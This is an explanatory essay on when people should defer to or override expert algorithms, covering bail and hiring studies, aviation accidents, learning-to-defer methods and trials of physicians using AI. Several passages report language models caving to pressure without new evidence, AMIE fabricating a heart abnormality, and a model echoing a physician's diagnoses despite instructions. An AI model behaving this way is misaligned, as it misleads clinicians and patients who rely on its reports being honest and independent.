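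But it is difficult to know in advance whose overrides to trust. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. A judge's experience, law degree, political party and tendency to override did not clearly predict performance. The only clear predictor was having worked in law enforcement, which was associated with worse performance.

The stronger and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked,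 but using it made most judges' decisions worse overall.

The study is a limited test of what people can learn by seeing someone in person. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A physician who examines a patient has a better chance of finding something decisive.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed algorithmic recommendations to detain defendants much more often just before the vote. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public pressure did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

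Managers who hire staff have shown a similar weakness. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Half of the workers left within about three months, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

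The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They compared 445 managers, who had made about 91,000 hires in total since the test began. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate, workers stayed about 6% less time. This held even among managers at the same location choosing from similar applicants.

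The researchers tested the exceptions more directly by comparing them with applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job at the same place in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers hired as exceptions don't seem to have made up for leaving sooner by working faster, although the data on output covered only about a quarter of hires.

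This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned down offers. The result was similar when they looked only at places with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also warn that a manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled or complex work.

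Overrides have worked better when the machine was malfunctioning. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare program to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Millar and Kerr set aside cases of this kind. The finding suggests that people may be better at noticing that a machine has gone badly wrong than at improving on it when it is working normally.

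An organisation can find out which overrides help by keeping a record of them. *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins, 2018) quotes Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson's advice that companies "keep score" of how human overrides compare with the algorithm. It can take many overrides to tell whether they help. If a physician has overridden the machine 20 times and was right 12 times, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so they may be doing more harm than good. A hospital would learn faster by grouping overrides by reason. It might find that overrides for misplaced electrodes are nearly always right but those based on a general impression of the patient usually aren't.

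### Should the machine's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about human experts. According to a view called preemption, the verdict of someone we recognise as more reliable than ourselves should replace our own reasons, not be added to them. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to act on the decision, and weighing it against their original opinions would defeat the purpose. Joseph Raz developed preemption for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Millar and Kerr don't use the term, but they recommend something very similar for expert machines.

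The main argument for preemption is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its judgment and yours risks making you less accurate (Lange 2025, *Epistemic Deference to AI*). In the running example, a physician who always defers gets 90 cases right, while one who follows their own opinion in a random third of the disagreements gets about 83 right.

Lange nevertheless rejects preemption, partly because an authority may not have considered everything you know. He thinks this is more dangerous with AI than with human experts. A system that is usually right can seem to have already considered your reasons, and it shows no hesitation that might warn you otherwise. If it also gives no explanation, a physician who discards their own reasons has none to replace them. Lange prefers a total-evidence view, in which the machine's answer is a weighty reason that you consider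 along with your others.

The two views usually recommend the same action. The machine's reading has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and the physician's has odds of 7 to 3. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 27 to 7 in favour of the machine, so the physician should still follow it. But on the total-evidence view the physician should be 79% confident that the machine is right, whereas a strict believer in preemption would ignore the disagreement and remain 90% confident. The lower figure is correct here, and it can affect decisions such as whether to order a further test.

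The total-evidence view therefore seems right about what to believe, but it is less obvious that people in a hurry should try to follow it. They would have to weigh their own reasons properly, which most of the judges in the bail study evidently failed to do. They might also count the same evidence twice, if the feature that worries the physician is one the machine has already used. A hospital could reasonably accept the view in principle and still tell its staff to follow the machine unless they can point to a specific fact it lacked.

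If there is time, Lange suggests giving the machine the additional fact and asking for a new assessment. With a language model, it is important to supply a fact and not just an objection. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with prepared phrases, such as a flat statement that the answer was false. The models kept their original claim in 65% of responses, softened it in 18%, and dropped or replaced it in 17%. That last share ranged from less than 1% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

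The study did not measure whether the changed answers were more accurate, and another language model classified most of the responses. But the challenges contained little or no new evidence, so a model that gave up a correct answer did so because of pressure. If a model changes its diagnosis after a physician objects, the change is not independent confirmation that the physician is right.

### Lange's four reasons for withholding deference

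Lange proposes that a user should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, and withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error;
- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

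An overconfident physician could easily abuse this list. Almost every patient has some feature missing from the machine's data, such as their colour or the way they describe the pain, so a physician can nearly always claim to meet the fourth condition. Lange requires only that the system plausibly didn't take the physician's reason into account, and doesn't say how strong that reason must be. The third condition is also open to abuse, because overconfident physicians will believe that they are authorities of comparable reliability.

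A hospital could prevent much of this by deciding in advance what satisfies each condition. It could list the types of patients for whom nobody has validated the program, such as those with pacemakers, and the program's known recurring errors. It could also name the cardiologists whose disagreement counts, based on their own results. Physicians would then check whether a condition applied instead of having to judge their own reliability.

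The fourth condition can't be settled in advance, because its purpose is to allow for facts that nobody anticipated. The hospital can still make it harder to abuse by requiring the physician to name a fact that a colleague can confirm and to say why it would change the diagnosis. "The electrodes are on the wrong limbs" would meet this requirement, but "I don't like the look of him" wouldn't. The requirement would exclude some good intuitions, since experienced physicians sometimes notice real trouble before they can say what it is. In the running example, though, following an intuition reduces errors only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements in which it occurs. A hospital that wanted to allow intuitions could check its record of overrides to see whether they are right that often.

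Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve this default deference. He would require sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect when one of the four conditions applies. He considers some narrow medical-imaging systems close to meeting these requirements.

### Two aviation cases

Pilots may have only seconds to choose between a machine's instruction and a human's, so aviation authorities have had to decide in advance which one pilots should follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which communicates with the same system in nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

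An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

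German investigators found that the rules for such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless this would endanger the aircraft. The rule resembles preemption, but it applies to pilots' actions, not their beliefs, so a pilot who suspects that the controller is right must still follow TCAS.

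TCAS was better informed than the controller, but the rule is also needed to keep both crews on the same plan. The controller's plan might well have worked if the cargo jet had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. The crews died because each followed a different plan. When machines coordinate the actions of several people, one person who overrides a machine can make it dangerous for the others to obey theirs. This problem does not arise when a physician and a program disagree about a single ECG.

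Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced the opposite problem. A program called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, pushed the nose down when the sensor indicated that it was too high, a condition that can cause a stall. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

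The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the crash. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand. They appear to have turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

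MCAS was not an expert machine in Millar and Kerr's sense, because nobody had shown that it could control the aircraft better than pilots, least of all with a faulty sensor. The pilots also had information that the program did not use, including readings from a second sensor on the other side of the nose. At Überlingen, by contrast, TCAS had prompt information about both aircraft, while the controller's radar updated only every few seconds and he was dividing his attention between two screens.

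The two rules that followed are therefore consistent, although one restricts the pilot and the other the machine. Pilots must still follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

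## Does it help to divide the cases or to keep a human as a check?

A hospital with a machine and several physicians can divide the cases between them, or it can let the machine decide and have a physician check the result. Either arrangement might do better than both the machine alone and the physicians alone, a result researchers call complementarity. Dividing the cases has worked well in tests on past medical records. The evidence for checking is weaker, because in experiments people with a machine's help do better on average than people without it, but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever is better.

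### Handing over doubtful cases

A deferral rule decides, case by case, whether the machine or the human judges. The simplest kind relies only on the machine's confidence and goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit and handing the case to somebody else costs c. If the machine's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should answer only if

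p > 1 − c

and hand over the case otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question in which c is 0.2. An ECG program following this rule would report a blocked artery if it put the probability above 80% and an open one if it put the probability below 20%. It would leave everything in between to a physician.

The cost c has to include the errors of whoever receives the case. In the running example, a physician who is wrong in 30% of cases adds 0.3 units to c, so the machine should keep any case in which it is more than 70% likely to be right. If the physician's time adds another 0.1 units, the threshold falls to 60%.

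All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. A machine that reports near-certainty about everything would never hand over a case under any sensible threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer.

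*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for handing over a case. The case may be borderline, so that the evidence fits two answers about equally well, or it may be unlike anything in the machine's training data. A confidence threshold suits borderline cases, but a neural network may be very confident about a kind of tracing it has never processed, so the threshold can miss unfamiliar cases, where unpredictable failures are most likely.

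*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets a guaranteed limit on errors using conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks the machine against a separate set of cases with known answers. The guarantee holds even if the machine's probabilities are wrong, but only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

### Learning where the human is weak

Chow's rule sets the same penalty for handing over any case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give an example where this is a mistake. A program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising the kind without pigment, so a confidence threshold sends those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the program should keep them. And if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should hand over fewer of that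 group's cases.

Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cost c with the human's expected loss on each case, an approach they called learning to defer. Chow's rule is the special case in which that loss is the same for every case. Their simpler version takes the score from an existing program and gives the human the cases that fall between two thresholds. They choose the thresholds to minimise the errors of the program and human together. They had trouble obtaining records of real decisions, so they simulated an accurate human, a strongly biased one and an inconsistent one. Deferring made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

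Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the diagnosis and the deferral rule together. For each past case they need the information the machine receives, the correct answer and the answer a human expert gave. The best rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. To approximate it, they add "defer" to the machine's list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" in the cases the expert got right. With ideal training, the scores come out as

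score of an answer = probability that it is correct ÷ (1 + h)

score of "defer" = h ÷ (1 + h)

where h is the probability that the expert is right about a case like this one. Suppose the machine gives a blocked artery a probability of 70% and an open one 30%, and physicians get such tracings right 80% of the time. The scores are 0.39 for "blocked", 0.17 for "open" and 0.44 for "defer", so the case goes to a physician. If the machine is 95% sure and physicians are right 67.5% of the time, "blocked" scores 0.57 and "defer" 0.40, so the machine decides.

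Training the two together also lets a simple model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases, with an expert who is always right about the larger group. A simple model may do badly on both groups if it has to fit both, but if it can defer to the expert on the larger group, it only has to fit the smaller one.

The method needs human answers to many cases whose correct answers are independently known, and few hospitals have such records. Mozannar and Sontag's own test on chest X-rays used simulated experts. A deferral rule can also go out of date when the staff change, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, so practical methods can only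 approximate it.

### How accurate the routing has to be

Suppose 80 of the 100 cases in the running example are routine and 20 are unusual, and the human is better only at the unusual ones.

| Type of case | Share of cases | Machine right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 67.5% |
| Unusual | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 70% |

If the hospital could send exactly the unusual cases to the human, the machine would get 76 of the 80 routine cases right and the human 16 of the 20 unusual ones. Together they would get 92 right, two more than the 90 the machine would get alone.

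A real rule will sometimes send the human a routine case. Each unusual case that goes to the human adds 0.1 correct answers on average, and each routine case subtracts 0.275. If u is the share of unusual cases among those the human receives, routing helps only when

0.1 × u > 0.275 × (1 − u)

which means that u must be more than about 73%. Suppose a rule recognises 90% of the unusual cases and wrongly flags 10% of the routine ones. That sounds accurate, but the human receives 18 unusual cases and 8 routine ones, so only 69% are unusual and the total falls to 89.6. If the rule wrongly flags only 5% of the routine cases, 82% are unusual and the total is 90.7.

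The gains are small here because physicians are only ten points better at the unusual cases. Routing also leaves them with far fewer cases to read. If the extra time raised their accuracy on the unusual ones to 90%, perfect routing would give 94 correct answers. The hospital could then tolerate more routing mistakes, since only 58% of the physicians' cases would need to be unusual.

### Deferral rules on medical records

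Google DeepMind (2023) described a test of a deferral rule called CoDoC on stored medical images. To build such a rule, developers need an existing program's confidence score, the clinicians' reading and the correct diagnosis for each past case. They can then work out at which scores the program is more accurate and at which the clinicians are. On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, without increasing the share of missed cancers. In the usual procedure, two people read each scan and a third settles disagreements. CoDoC also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

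These results are encouraging, but Google DeepMind calls the settings hypothetical, and no patient's care depended on the rule. The clinicians in the records had read both easy and difficult scans. Clinicians who received only the scans the program couldn't settle would see a different mix of cases, probably with more cancers, and might read scans differently as a result.

A similar rule divides liver scans between a program and radiologists, which is worthwhile because their skills differ. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, the program was better at recognising early scarring, and radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the advanced stage. Dividing the scans reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

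How much work a deferral rule saves depends on how well it measures the machine's uncertainty. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) compared two deferral rules for detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Both scored the same on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, but the rule with an explicit estimate of uncertainty handed 36% of patients to a human, compared with 69% for the other.

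### Combining two readings by a fixed rule

Instead of dividing the cases, a hospital can have both the machine and a physician read every tracing and combine their answers mechanically. Campagner and colleagues discuss two simple rules, one that reports a condition only if both find it and one that reports it if either does. Suppose the machine's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the physician's are both 70%, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients with chest pain, 50 have a blocked artery. On average, we should expect:

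| Rule for calling the cath lab | Blocked arteries missed | False alarms | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reports a blockage | 5 | 95 | 90% |
| Both report a blockage | 18.5 | 28.5 | 95.3% |
| Either reports a blockage | 1.5 | 351.5 | 64.7% |

Calling the team only when the physician and the machine both report a blockage roughly halves the number of errors compared with using the machine alone, even though the physician is much less accurate and can't tell when the machine is wrong. But it more than triples the number of misses, so it does less harm than the machine alone only if a miss is less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. Calling the team when either reports a blockage does less harm than the machine alone only if a miss is more than about 73 times as harmful as a false alarm.

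A fixed rule can also combine the two readings. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, researchers took a weighted average of a program's probability and the clinician's stated confidence, giving the program 70% of the weight with junior clinicians and 50% with senior ones. The combined reading with senior clinicians was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% for those clinicians alone. The program alone averaged 97% across several sets of images, so with 100 test cases its apparent disadvantage against the combined reading was about one case.

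### What happens when people weigh the advice themselves

In most hospitals, a physician reads the machine's advice and decides how much weight to give it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on this kind of joint judgment, following up a meta-analysis they had published in 2024. Both express their results as Hedges' g, which puts different measures of performance on one scale:

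g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

with a slight correction for small samples. If physicians average 70 points on a test and the standard deviation of their scores is 10, a g of 0.5 means that physicians with AI average 75.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI |
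| People with AI compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 (95% CI 0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI compared with the better of people or AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (95% CI −0.52 to −0.18) |

On the physicians' test, the 2026 figures would mean that physicians with AI score 5.3 points higher than physicians alone, but 3.5 points lower than whichever of the two does better alone. The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern did not depend on older technology.

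The estimate of the shortfall is less certain than that of the gain. It comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also chose the better performer after seeing each experiment's results, which favours whichever side was lucky. If people and AI were equally good and an experiment tested 25 of each, choosing this way would produce a g of about −0.1 even if working together did no harm. This bias probably explains some, but not all, of the −0.35.

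The averages also hide large differences between experiments. These differences, not chance, accounted for more than 90% of the variation in results. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

Experiments in which people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different parts of a task, had better results on both comparisons. This is consistent with the argument for deferral rules, although those rules divide up cases rather than tasks. When a task is divided, a physician might examine the patient while a program reads the tracing, and both contribute to the same diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, since experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the others in other ways.

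### Three trials with physicians

Three randomised trials with physicians had quite different results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

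Some of the gap may have arisen because the physicians lacked practice in using GPT-4, not because they ignored good advice. The researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when they tested it alone, while the physicians had to write their own.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the program each analysed the case, and the program then showed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the program's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after they saw the program's analysis and revised their answers. The program alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used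 it.

The 75% was the baseline for both groups, so no group reviewed the cases again without AI. Some of the seven-point improvement may come from having another chance to think.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient's records, one with help from Google's AMIE. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. Important information was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it.

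The cardiologists also reported clinically significant fabrications by AMIE in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that did not appear in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually catch such fabrications. But the 6.5% includes only those the cardiologists noticed, so we can't tell from the trial how many they missed. The lower error rate is better evidence, because it suggests that AMIE's help prevented more damage than any missed fabrications caused.

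| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, average score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues, assessments with a significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% | Not tested |

Everett's physicians gained more than Goh's, which Everett and colleagues credit to the design, because it gave every physician a structured comparison instead of an empty chat window. Their physicians were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial by Everett and colleagues' count. A better model probably does not explain the difference, since the programs had similar median scores when tested alone.

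In the cardiology trial, the cardiologists had information that AMIE lacked. They could look at the original images, while AMIE received only written reports. In one case AMIE interpreted two measurements of how well a patient's heart pumped as contradictory, but the cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had been treated between them. AMIE seems to have helped mainly by reminding cardiologists of things they had left out. It is probably easier to judge whether a suggested test is worth adding than to decide which of two diagnoses is right.

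The order of work also matters if the hospital wants an independent second opinion. Everett and colleagues found that the program's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the sampled cases when the program went first, but in 48% when it had already received the physician's answer. This happened even though the program was instructed to disregard that answer. Such agreement may reassure the physician without providing new evidence.

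### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In their study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

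A hospital therefore can't estimate the value of a human check from how well its physicians do alone. In the running example, a physician working alone might get right 7 of the 10 cases the machine gets wrong, but would probably correct fewer of them after seeing the machine's answer. But ordinary advice is mostly correct, and following correct advice helps. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the program's analysis.

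Physicians can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The program was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but on average its advice did not improve their accuracy. They benefited when they were unsure and the program was confident, and did worse when the program was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes that the program read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would avoid much of the difficulty of joint judgment, but nobody would catch the program's confident errors.

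Rare failures are especially hard to catch. If a machine fails disastrously once in 5,000 cases, a physician who checks 20 cases a day will encounter a failure about every 250 working days and approve thousands of harmless results in between. Campagner and colleagues found a related "dominance trap" in an analysis of seven clinical case studies. When the machine is much more accurate than the humans, the humans correct it less, and the combination may then fail to improve on the machine alone.

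### Losing the skill to check

A physician who relies on a machine may also lose the skills needed to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. In colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

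This was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. The best randomised evidence is about learning a skill rather than keeping one. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. Experienced physicians may keep the skills they have more easily than students learn new ones. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review don't show how AI affects skills over the longer term.

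Dividing the cases does not remove this risk, because physicians lose most of their routine practice. In the routing example, the human is right in 80% of the unusual cases and the machine in 70%. If lack of practice lowered the human's accuracy by ten points, routing would have no benefit, and a hospital that relied on old accuracy tests would not know it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both come from the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They cite an experiment by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which people estimated an unknown number using one computer's estimate and three reports. Each report averaged that estimate with one from a different computer. Participants had enough information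 to undo the averaging, but many treated all four figures as independent. Averaging the four figures gives the first computer's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of the correct 25%.

The same mistake can make a physician's diagnosis worse. Suppose a blocked artery and an open one are equally likely at first. Taken alone, a feature of the tracing makes a blockage three times as likely as an open artery, while the patient's history makes an open artery four times as likely as a blockage. Together they give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of a blockage. The machine has only the tracing, so it reports a 75% chance. The physician has already taken the tracing into account, so the report adds no new evidence. But a physician who treats it as new will multiply the odds by three again, giving 9 to 4, and conclude that the chance of a blockage is 69%.

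Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of people who make this mistake. In the model, when the machine's information overlaps little with the human's, its advice helps, although a sufficiently accurate machine does better alone. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes people's decisions worse, and only a better machine improves them. With large overlap, it is always best to let either the human or the machine decide alone.

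These results depend on the assumption that people don't learn to use the advice better. If the results hold in practice, a hospital would gain little from a second physician who reads the same tracing as the machine and sees its answer. It would gain more from someone who examines the patient, because that person can find evidence the machine didn't have.

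## Why do people prefer human control when the machine errs less?

In the running example, the human gets 300 of every 1,000 cases wrong and the machine gets 100 wrong, so keeping the human in charge leads to 200 extra errors. A hospital with 20 such cases a day would make about 1,460 more mistakes a year. To justify those mistakes, human control would have to bring a benefit as valuable as avoiding one error in every five cases.

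Some people who choose the human don't realise they are accepting more errors, because they think the human is more accurate. Others know this but think control is worth having anyway. The person who chooses is often not the one who suffers from the errors.

### Losing faith after seeing a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this tendency. In three of them, participants and a statistical model used the same application data to forecast how well business students had done. Before the paid round, participants saw how the model had performed, how the human had performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, which were usually their own.

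Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it forecast better than the humans did. The humans' forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's when predicting outcomes for business students, and 90% to 97% more when predicting airline traffic. Of the people who saw both records, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

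It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no results expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 US states perfectly, and it got 6 right. But they also expected the human to get about 17 right, and the human got 2, so the human's record should have been at least as disappointing.

Dietvorst and colleagues do not know whether people would still abandon a model that was many times more accurate than the human. In the running example, the human makes three times as many errors as the machine. This gap is wider than any in these studies, although they measured the size of errors, not their number. So we can't assume that most people would reject a machine with such a large lead.

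### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

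weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The same advice would move someone's first guess of 143 pounds to 152 if it seemed to come from an algorithm, but only to 149 if it seemed to come from other people. Participants also favored the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight than other people's.

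The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the people in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model perform mostly preferred it or were indifferent. Many people seem to trust a machine at first and lose that trust when they see it err.

People's willingness to defer also depends on whose judgment the machine would replace. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be overconfidence in oneself, and experts may be especially prone to it. In a study by Logg and colleagues, 70 professionals who worked on US national security gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The group was small and differed from the public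 in many ways, but the result is a concern for hospitals, where an expert usually decides whether to defer.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, suggest the task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task needs personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it has done at least as well as people at both kinds of task. Part of the reason may be that patients expect a machine to be less accurate for them because it will overlook what is unusual about them. If so, evidence that the machine works for patients like them could change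 their minds.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to an AI system about 56% of the time. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. A general dislike of machines therefore seems too weak to explain why someone would accept three times as many errors from a human.

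### What people will pay for control

People may want control even when they know it won't improve the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model.

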